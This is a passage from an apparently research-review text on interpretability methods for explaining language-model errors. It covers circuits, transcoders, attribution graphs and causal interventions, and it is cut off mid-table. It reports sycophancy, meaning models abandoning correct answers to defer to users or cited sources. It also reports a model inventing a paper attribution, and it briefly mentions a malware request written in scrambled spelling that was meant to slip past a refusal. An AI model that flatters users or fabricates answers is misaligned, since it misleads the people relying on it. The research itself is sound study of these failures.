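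The object also mattered in a separate experiment. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let GPT-2 small continue 300 similar sentences freely. It failed to produce the right name in 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys", but in only 19 of the other 255. (Any other word counted as a failure, so not all of these failures were wrong names.) They also found an internal signal that was far stronger in the failures. When they removed it for the sentences about keys, accuracy did not improve, going from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. A signal can accompany failure without causing it, so it matters that Zhang and colleagues could make the wrong answers appear and disappear.

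Errors with causes outside the task circuit may be fairly common. In *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), seven language models had to close the right number of parentheses in a line of code. GPT-2 XL scored 0 percent on lines that needed three or four closing parentheses. But some of its heads favoured the right answer, and multiplying the output of the ten most reliable heads by a constant raised accuracy to about 100 percent. Rai and colleagues conclude that less reliable parts of the network had outweighed the reliable ones.

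In another model, CodeLlama, a single head reached nearly 100 percent accuracy, compared with 96 percent for the whole network. This head would be a very compact surrogate for CodeLlama's successes, but it would not explain the failures, because those depend on the parts of the network that outweigh it.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Ablation also affects the parts that researchers keep. A head in the circuit receives averages or activity from other prompts instead of its usual inputs, and may respond differently. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), much the same team as in the previous study, investigated in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether this could give the wrong circuit a higher faithfulness score than the right one.

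They ran four automatic methods with many random starting points on four tasks: naming the indirect object, completing a range of years, documenting Python arguments and predicting acronyms. They then compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same method. One number for each circuit was its faithfulness, this time measured by KL divergence. The other was how often it gave the network's answer on new prompts, including the network's wrong answers. (For the years, they instead counted how often the circuit gave a valid completion.)

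With resample ablation, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. In these pairs, the preferred circuit was worse by only 1 to 2 percentage points on average. The failures were larger with *zero ablation*, which sets the removed signals to zero. When Geng and colleagues made circuits for the year task by swapping parts in and out of a known circuit, zero ablation misranked 53 percent of the pairs, and the preferred circuit in those pairs was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

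To test whether the altered inputs were responsible, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals that ablation had replaced. In 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that put the better circuit first on both sets. For 60 pairs, they needed to restore only about 5 percent of the groups of connections they considered, typically the connections into a single part of the network. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the successes because the same restoration also had to work on new prompts.

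This study does not show whether circuits that fail to reproduce the network's errors score higher on faithfulness, because it counts right and wrong answers together. Each task had only 100 test prompts. On the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small is wrong about nine times in 1,000, a sample of that size would usually contain one error or none. Ranking circuits by how well they reproduce errors would require hundreds of errors, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

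### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Some circuits seem to contain many small rules instead of a single method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position. Later layers raise the scores of plausible answers. The important components in those layers are *neurons*, single units that each add a fixed pattern to the network's activity in proportion to how active they are.

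Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule of thumb. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when the answer has a certain pattern of digits. No single neuron identifies 158, but many of them raise its score slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

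Of the 200 neurons kept in each of the later layers, about 1.5 percent of the total, 91 percent could be matched to a rule. Switching off the neurons for a rule reduced accuracy on prompts where the rule applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent. The larger circuit containing these neurons had a faithfulness of 0.96.

That figure doesn't cover errors, because Nikankin and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, both to find the circuit and to test it. They also rated the circuit by how high the right answer scored relative to the top answer. In a separate analysis, they compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more relevant neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that the model fails when too few rules apply, but those neurons promoted the right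 answer slightly less.

This only partly explains the error because it leaves out what pushes the model towards wrong answers. The model answers with the highest-scoring number, so it could err because the push towards the right answer is weak or because the push towards a wrong one is strong. Explaining why the model answered 168, for example, would require adding up the pushes towards 168 as well, then checking that the circuit gives 168 on its own.

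In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied arithmetic problems that a model gets right in one form and wrong in another. Llama-3-8B correctly solved 96.9 percent of multiplications written as Python code, but only 75.4 percent of those written in ordinary symbols. They identified neurons that matter in symbols, code and word problems alike, then copied these neurons' activity from a successful run into a failed one. This corrected over 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

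So the failures pass through the neurons that produce right answers. But these neurons are in the later layers, where the model forms its answer, and their activity in the successful run may already represent the right number. Copying that activity could supply the answer without fixing whatever went wrong earlier. The researchers again found the neurons using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

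Boosting reliable parts was also less effective for arithmetic than for parentheses. Rai and colleagues used it to raise Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication from 14 to 35 percent, but Llama3-8B's on addition only from 82 to 84 percent. Interference from unreliable parts doesn't seem to account for most of the remaining errors.

### Starting from the errors

Another approach builds the explanation from the errors themselves. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes each answer one digit at a time from the left, and each digit depends on the carry from the columns further right. Suppose the next two columns add up to 19 and 8. Dividing the first by 10 and the second by 100 gives 1.9 + 0.08 = 1.98, which rounds down to a carry of 1. If the second column had added up to 10 instead, the total would have been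 2.00 and the carry 2.

Wen and colleagues propose that the network estimates this total, Φ, with some random noise and then rounds down. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and σ is the typical size of the noise, the chance of an error is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than z standard deviations above its average. A value of σ ≈ 0.05 fits the network's errors best. With this value, the predicted chance of error is 34 percent at Φ = 1.98 and practically zero at Φ = 1.5. The fitted curve accounts for 80 percent of the variation in how often the network is off by one at different values of Φ.

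The theory also predicts that answers near the boundary between two carries should be easy to change. Wen and colleagues pushed the network's internal activity along the direction that separates one carry from the next, and answers near a boundary changed after a much smaller push than answers far from one. In another test, they read the column's sum and the carry from the network's activity, computed each digit from these two readings, and got 86.7 percent right. The carry reading was the main source of error. Replacing it with the true carry raised accuracy to 96 percent, while replacing the sum reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5 percent.

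This formula is a very compact account of errors and explains why the wrong answers are usually off by one. Close calls, which complicated the comparison of circuits, are the main part of this explanation. But the formula gives only a probability, so it can't predict which of two sums with Φ = 1.98 the network will get wrong. Wen and colleagues have also not traced the calculation to a full circuit.

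Larger models make similar mistakes, along with others that the formula doesn't cover. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined additions by three leading models of 2025 and found two main kinds of mistake. One was carrying wrongly when a column added up to 9 or 10, which fits the theory of noisy rounding. The other was lining up one number's digits with the wrong columns. Together, these made up 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

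Misplaced digits seem more like a failure of attention. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes errors to attention that isn't precise enough to pick out one item among many similar ones, and derives a formula for how often this should happen. Error rates alone may not distinguish this theory from noisy rounding, since both can predict more errors in longer sums. One test would be to change where the network attends and, separately, its estimate of the carry, and see which change corrects a given wrong answer. *Close enough?* (2026) compares the pattern of errors in multiplication with the rounding theory but leaves tests inside the network to future work.

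## Replacement models built from sparse features

The attention heads and neurons in a circuit are often hard to interpret. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them. Researchers can rewrite a network's activity in units that are easier to interpret, put the rewritten version back into the network, and trace how it leads to an answer.

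### Rewriting activity as a few features

While a language model processes a token, its activity at any point is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them non-zero. A *sparse autoencoder* approximates this list by adding up a few patterns, called *features*, from a large learned collection.

1. Score every feature, by multiplying the activity by that feature's weights, number by number, and adding up the results.
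2. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. The features with non-zero scores are the active ones.
3. Multiply each active feature's pattern by its score and add up the results.

In symbols,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the original activity, x̂ is the rewritten version, W_enc contains the scoring weights, W_dec contains the patterns, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec, b and c to make the remainder, x − x̂, small over a large sample of text. Some versions keep every score above a learned threshold instead of a fixed number of scores. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active.

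*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studies public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model. They have 32,768 features and keep 16 for each token. In the two layers Li examined most closely, they leave 12.5 and 14.8 percent of the variation in activity unexplained.

An autoencoder describes activity at one point but not the calculation that produced it. In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a *feed-forward block* of neurons processes each token separately. A *transcoder* reads the activity that enters this block and uses sparse features to approximate what comes out, so it can take the block's place. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later one. The approximate output of the block in layer ℓ is

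ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_(m→ℓ) a_m

where the sum runs over all layers m up to and including ℓ, a_m lists how active the features of layer m are, and W_(m→ℓ) contains the patterns that they add to layer ℓ.

### Running the network on features alone

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They then replaced all the feed-forward blocks with the transcoders and left the attention layers unchanged. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts.

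The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. This left out easy prompts, on which agreement would have been higher. Because the original model was right every time, every disagreement was a mistake by the replacement model, and the 50 percent figure doesn't measure how often the replacement model reproduces the original's errors.

One reason for the disagreements is that remainders build up from layer to layer, as they did when Salfati replaced layers with linear formulas. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes a similar problem in image models. Performance stayed close to the original when only late blocks were replaced, but fell when the replacement covered every layer and every part of the image.

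Recent transcoders still leave much of a model's activity unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues' best transcoders left about 11.5 percent of the activity unexplained in the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent in Haiku. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller transcoders, with about 1.2 million features, for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Their best version left 27 percent unexplained. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was over 40 percent in some middle layers, and letting those layers use more features lowered it by less than two percentage points.

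### Matching the network exactly

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make two further changes. They run the original network on the prompt, record what the transcoder misses at every token and layer, and add it back. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the factors by which the network rescales its activity, at their values from that run. The resulting *local replacement model* reproduces the network's output for that prompt exactly, including any wrong answer.

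This match is guaranteed, because g + (f − g) = f for any surrogate. The bank's analyst could do the same for the borrower in the first section by adding the missing 5 points to the rules' forecast of 85. The rules would then reproduce the network's bad forecast of 90, but nobody would know where the 5 points came from. The match also holds only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, because the remainders differ for every input. A new prompt requires another run of the original network, so a local replacement model can't predict errors in advance.

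Researchers draw the local replacement model's calculation as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the remainders and the possible outputs. The weight of a line from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection between them. With attention frozen, the weights of the lines into a feature add up to its score. The *remainder nodes* are the "error nodes" mentioned in the first section. Lines lead only out of them, so a graph can show what a remainder affected but not what produced it.

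### How much of a wrong answer is unexplained?

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", and its graph has the following lines. The numbers are invented, and a real graph would be far larger. The final node, Sydney's lead, is Sydney's score minus Canberra's.

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Australia" | "Australian cities" feature | +4 |
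| Early remainder | "Australian cities" feature | +1 |
| The word "capital" | "Capital cities" feature | +5 |
| "Australian cities" feature | Sydney's lead | +3 |
| "Capital cities" feature | Sydney's lead | −4 |
| Late remainder | Sydney's lead | +3 |

The lead is 3 − 4 + 3 = 2, so the graph gives the same wrong answer as the network.

To find out how much of the influence on this answer comes from remainders, ignore the signs and divide each weight by the total going into the same node. The three lines into Sydney's lead become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The lines into "Australian cities" become 0.8 and 0.2. The influence of a route is the product of the shares along it:

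- Late remainder to Sydney's lead: 0.3
- Early remainder to "Australian cities" to Sydney's lead: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

So 36 percent of the influence starts in a remainder, and the other 64 percent starts in the words. For a large graph, one can put the shares into a matrix A. Its square, A², then gives the influence of all two-step routes, A³ gives that of three-step routes, and the total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

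where I is the identity matrix.

Ameisen and colleagues call the share of influence that starts in the words the *replacement score*. For one of their example prompts it was 0.61, so 39 percent of the influence came from remainders. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the score for the same prompt was 0.37. Their more lenient *completeness score* is the share of each node's direct inputs that comes from words and features, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The same two graphs scored 0.80 and 0.78, respectively, on this measure.

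The 36 percent share is calculated without signs, so it doesn't show whether the remainders caused the error. With signs included, the late remainder adds 3 points to Sydney's lead. The early remainder supplies a fifth of the input to "Australian cities", so it adds another 0.6. If both features stayed active without the remainders, the lead would be 2 − 3.6 = −1.6 and the answer would be Canberra, so the error depends on the unexplained part of the graph.

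Suppose instead that the "capital cities" feature had added 4 points to Sydney's lead and the late remainder had subtracted 3. The remainders' share would still be 36 percent, but the features would have produced the error despite the remainders. Anyone using a graph to explain a wrong answer should therefore report both the remainders' share of the influence and how much they add to that answer's lead. Some graphs do not allow the second calculation because they have no nodes for the remainders. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), for example, builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, but includes nodes only for words, features and outputs.

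Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimated that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### What is in the remainder?

Some remainders probably contain concepts that the transcoder has not learned. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, that Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were remainder nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do badly on such unusual text.

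In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate missing concepts from other kinds of remainder. They fitted a linear formula to predict an autoencoder's remainder from the original activity. It predicted about half of the remainder, with a range of 15 to 72 percent across autoencoders. A similar formula predicted over 90 percent of the variation in the remainder's size.

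The predictable part shrank as autoencoders grew, which suggests that it includes concepts a larger autoencoder would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size if the number of active features did not change. Autoencoders trained on the unpredictable part found features that were harder to interpret. Both parts affected the network's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise. If these trends continue, larger autoencoders will reduce the remainder but not eliminate it.

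Remainders can also carry information that later, interpretable features depend on. Researchers tested this on the language model Gemma-2 2B, using sentences that require it to choose between a singular and a plural verb. When they replaced most of the remainders at the last word with their averages, the circuit's faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in two later layers brought it back to roughly 0.8. In an attribution graph, those features could look like a satisfactory explanation even though much of their input came from remainders. The experiment used only sentences on which the model confidently preferred the right verb, so the role of remainders in its errors is unknown.

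A large remainder can have little effect on the model's predictions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a simpler method that keeps only the most active neurons in each block and corrects their combined output with a learned linear formula. The simpler method left much more of the blocks' output unexplained, but the model's predictions stayed closer to the original's than they did with transcoders. Some of what transcoders reproduce must therefore make little difference to the model's behaviour, and reducing the remainder doesn't always explain the model's answer better.

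### Steps that the graph leaves out

Attribution graphs don't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, because they take the attention patterns from the original run. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, of which the correct one was (B), 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marking the correct option was active after "(B)", but not how the model had identified that option as correct.

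If the model had chosen the wrong date, the graph would have had the same gap. A graph of this kind would also help little with the previous section's sentence about Courtney and the bone, because it would show heads copying "Courtney" but not why they attended to that name.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps of the calculation. For example, suppose a network receives four yes-or-no inputs and answers yes if the first two differ from each other and so do the last two. Its first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer checks that both found a difference. Only four combinations of inputs lead to a yes. A cross-layer transcoder could have a first-layer feature for each combination that writes "yes" directly into the second layer's output.

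This shortcut leaves no remainder in either layer, but it omits the second step. Training encourages it because the penalty on active features barely rises when an active feature also writes to a later layer. When researchers built this network by hand and trained transcoders on it, the cross-layer transcoder learned the shortcut, but the single-layer ones did not. If a fault in the second layer made the network answer yes when only one pair differed, a similar shortcut could reproduce every wrong answer and still attribute them to the wrong layer.

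Larger models show signs of the same problem. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But the single-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, and if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits this interaction.

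### Testing a graph on the original network

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them by changing features' activity in the original network. In one test, Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph had one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This makes sense if the approximate size was unaffected and the last digit now came from adding 9 to itself. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

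More systematic tests also gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original network. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the network and in the local replacement model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but very different after several more layers.

Li's study of sparse autoencoders helps explain why such predictions go wrong. A graph's predictions rely on the same features staying active after an intervention. In five pairs of neighbouring layers, however, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. A tiny change can move a feature from just below the cutoff into the top k, and its activity then jumps from zero to the cutoff value.

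Li therefore recalculated which features would be active after each intervention. For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, this reduced the typical error in predicted feature activity from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But when Li put the predicted activity back into the model, the more accurate prediction gave worse forecasts of the model's output. In a test of verb agreement, the average error was 0.285 with the recalculation, 0.146 without it, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

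The problem was that Li's test, like a local replacement model, held the remainder fixed. When a feature suddenly becomes active, its pattern adds more to the reconstruction than the network's activity really changed by, and in the real network a change in the remainder cancels the excess. Even if the remainder's original value is known exactly, its value after an intervention is not. To find out whether a wrong answer would become right without a certain feature, researchers should therefore make the change in the original network and run it to the end. (Gross and colleagues' worst-case method avoids guessing the remainder's value, but it gives up much of its precision to do so.)

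### Would another training run give the same graph?

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so two training runs can divide the same activity into different features. To see how much this affects the graphs, Li trained eight pairs of autoencoders on the same two layers of Pythia-70M. Each run's graph recorded how strongly each feature in one layer affected each feature in the next. Li then tried to reconstruct one run's graph from another's.

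Pairing each feature with at most one feature from the other run recovered only 22 percent of the graph, measured by squared weights. Allowing each feature to match a combination of several recovered 57 percent. The runs had therefore found much of the same structure but divided it into features differently.

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, which makes them less stable between training runs. Li measured how much of the part of one run's graph involving active features could be recovered from a second run's features. Using all of the second run's features recovered 85 percent, but using only the active ones recovered 47 percent. Most of this loss came from features just below the cutoff for being active, since adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73 percent of the loss. Small differences in training can therefore change which features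 appear in a graph.

Li's results are for autoencoders on a very small model, and cross-layer transcoders could be either more stable or less. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single-layer transcoders vary between runs too. In one with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 7,600 of those closely matched a single neuron in the original network. Researchers could therefore have found most of these 9,800 features by looking at neurons. Many of the features without a close match represented recognisable concepts, but varied more from run to run.

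If one run's graph attributes a wrong answer to a particular feature, another run's graph may attribute it to a different set of features. An explanation based on a broader group, such as all the features for a certain city, might be more consistent between runs, and Ameisen and colleagues already combine related features in this way. But a consistent explanation can still misrepresent the network's mechanism, because a cross-layer transcoder could take the same shortcut in every run. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) ranks faithfulness to the mechanism above consistency between runs.

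### Why a model invents an answer

Lindsey and colleagues' study of invented answers comes closest to using these graphs to explain a real error. They prompted Haiku to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays. Its reply was an apology and a statement that it had no record of a sports figure by that name. The same prompt about Michael Jordan produced "Basketball".

In the graph for Batkin, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. Features that respond to almost any user question activated this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activated it further. In the graph for Jordan, features for the basketball player activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group.

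This account suggests how a model could invent an answer. If a name is familiar enough to activate the "known answer" features, the model may answer even when it lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues found a natural example when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined.

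Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were also active, more weakly, for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. Lindsey and colleagues then tested this explanation by changing features in Haiku itself.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
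| Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Activate "known answer" features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

These experiments are good evidence that the "known answer" features can control whether Haiku answers or declines. Changing the features worked in both directions and altered what the original model wrote, so the result doesn't depend on the guaranteed match between the local replacement model and the network. The Karpathy experiment also changed the outcome of a real error.

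The graph for the wrong answer was not enough to find this cause. Attribution graphs show only active features, and the model gave the Karpathy answer partly because its "can't answer" features were not active enough. Lindsey and colleagues knew to look for those features because they had compared prompts about known and unknown names. Without a similar prompt that the model handles correctly, an analyst could easily miss an error caused by suppression.

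The failure to make Haiku decline the Jordan question shows that the account is incomplete. Most of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Such strong interventions might change the answer through a process that plays little part in the model's ordinary behaviour. They also examined in detail only one invented answer that the model gave without intervention, so it is unclear how many others have the same cause.

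The account also explains why Haiku answered the question about Karpathy at all, but not why it named that paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the paper was a plausible guess because it is famous in Karpathy's field, but they did not trace how the model chose it.

The "known answer" features may be just as active when Haiku correctly names one of Karpathy's papers. If so, they help explain why it doesn't decline to answer, but they can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. To check this, researchers could ask Haiku to name a paper by each of several hundred authors, compare the answers with publication records, and measure how active the features were for each answer. They could then suppress the features by the same amount on every question and count how many wrong answers and how many right answers turn into refusals.

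## When a matching description also names a cause

The smallest surrogate for a language model is a sentence, such as "the model agrees with whatever the user says". This sentence predicts, for example, that if a user claims the capital of Australia is Sydney, the model will say so too. Researchers call this fault *sycophancy*. For a sycophantic model, the sentence may correctly predict many errors, including the specific wrong answers.

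"The model agrees with users" is much weaker as an explanation than as a description. Using it to explain why the model said "Sydney" after the user did only restates the pattern. It also implies that the cause is deference to the user in particular, which seems to be mostly wrong.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, then added a claim for a wrong option and varied who made it. The models often followed the user, but they followed an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool far more often. When the user and a seemingly reliable source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. It made little difference whether the user or only an independent grader would see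 the answer. The user did matter somewhat, since unsupported claims had more effect coming from the user than from a neutral third party.

A better description might be "the model moves towards claims in its prompt, and moves further when they look well supported". The two descriptions make the same predictions when only the user makes a claim, so no number of such prompts could show which is right. Their predictions differ when a prompt quotes a textbook with a misprint.

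### Can a reader predict the model from a description?

Language models can also write longer descriptions of their own behaviour. One way to judge these descriptions is by whether they help a reader predict what the model will do on new inputs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models acted as readers. They saw one case with the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

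gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. But for 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women changed places.

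Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, got much worse results from general self-descriptions. They asked models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and compared the replies with measured rates across nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they gave the models the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the subject.

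These results are compatible because an explanation of one judgement can identify the detail that decided it, such as the patient's age, and so help predict judgements about similar patients, while a general self-description may contain little beyond common knowledge about AI assistants. Such knowledge can predict errors that most assistants make, but it can't explain why one model fails where others succeed.

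Readers can also predict errors without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models had to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where half of the outputs were wrong. A reader that always chose the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers with no explanations and no examples scored above 0.7, so they matched at least 40 percent of the errors. Presumably, the readers and the classifiers found the same texts confusing. Adding explanations made little difference. A description deserves credit only for the errors that readers couldn't have predicted without it. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra errors in the test set to make this visible.

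### What a causal claim adds

A causal explanation includes a claim about what would happen under an intervention, in which someone changes one thing and leaves everything else alone. A description can match all past behaviour without including such a claim.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from a real coding mistake. A user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than "max", then adds "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed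 it.

"Gemma misstates the range of this function" accurately describes the original responses but doesn't predict what renaming would do. "The names mislead Gemma" implies that renaming should prevent the error, a prediction the experiment could have disproved.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of these experiments and used them to test three tools that interpret a network's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. Another language model read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's outputs contained an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect. A list of concepts active during an error is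 therefore still a description, even though it comes from inside the network.

### Swapping values inside the network

Renaming the numbers identifies a cause in the prompt, but not the steps by which the names lead to the wrong range. Researchers can test a claim about those steps using *causal abstraction*. They write down a simple causal model, map each of its variables to some of the network's internal values, and check whether changing those values has the effect the simple model predicts.

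Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers whose total is below 100. The simple model has two internal variables: T, the sum of the tens digits, and K, the carry from the units. The tens digit of the answer is T + K. For 36 + 59, T is 8 and K is 1, which gives the 9 in 95. For 12 + 34, T is 4 and K is 0, which gives the 4 in 46.

The researcher runs the network on 36 + 59, but replaces the values that supposedly represent K with those from 12 + 34. If the simple model is right, the tens digit should become 8 + 0 and the answer 85. Swapping T instead should give 4 + 1 and the answer 55. These swaps are called *interchange interventions*, and the share of them that produce the predicted answer is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. The swaps are needed to test whether the network uses a separate carry, because any network that adds correctly gives 95 and 46 on ordinary runs.

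The same method can locate an error. Suppose the network answers 85 to 36 + 59, and the researcher suspects that it has lost the carry. They can copy the values for K from 27 + 45, which has a carry of 1 and which the network correctly answers with 72. If the answer to 36 + 59 changes to 95, a wrong carry probably caused the error. If it stays at 85, the network may have computed the carry but failed to add it. Because the correct answers to the two sums have different tens digits, the researcher can also tell whether the swap accidentally copied the finished tens digit instead of the carry, which would give 75.

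Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used similar swaps to study sycophantic errors in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They selected questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but wrongly when the user stated a wrong one. They also made a version with no opinion in which they swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, so the model chose a different letter but still answered correctly.

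They then copied the activity at the last token, one layer at a time, from a run on the plain question into runs on the other two versions. If this restores the original answer, the information that changed the answer must pass through that point. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying began to restore the original answer at layer 17 for the version with exchanged letters, but around layer 12 for the version with an opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the last token before the model retrieves its answer.

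In Llama, a small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion. Ablating them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the signal was spread across more heads. Mostly the same heads were involved when the questions had no lettered options. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer. The description "The model agrees with whatever the user says" therefore covers at least two mechanisms, and a repair aimed at one may not affect the other.

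### Choosing the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats all these tests as ways of asking questions about a network. Some are about its ordinary outputs, and others about what it would do after an intervention. For an explanation e, which the paper treats as a surrogate, the average discrepancy from the network's answers is

L(e) = E[D(q(f), Sₑ(q))]

Here q is a question drawn from a chosen range, q(f) is the true answer for the network, Sₑ(q) is the surrogate's answer, and D measures the distance between the two answers. Ordinary fidelity uses only questions about outputs on unmodified inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L when the questions are about swaps and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Someone who wants to explain errors can choose questions about the inputs that the network gets wrong and about changes that might correct those errors.

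The paper lists four ways in which an explanation can fail.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample or training run would give a different explanation | A fresh sample of census records changes a local surrogate's top feature |
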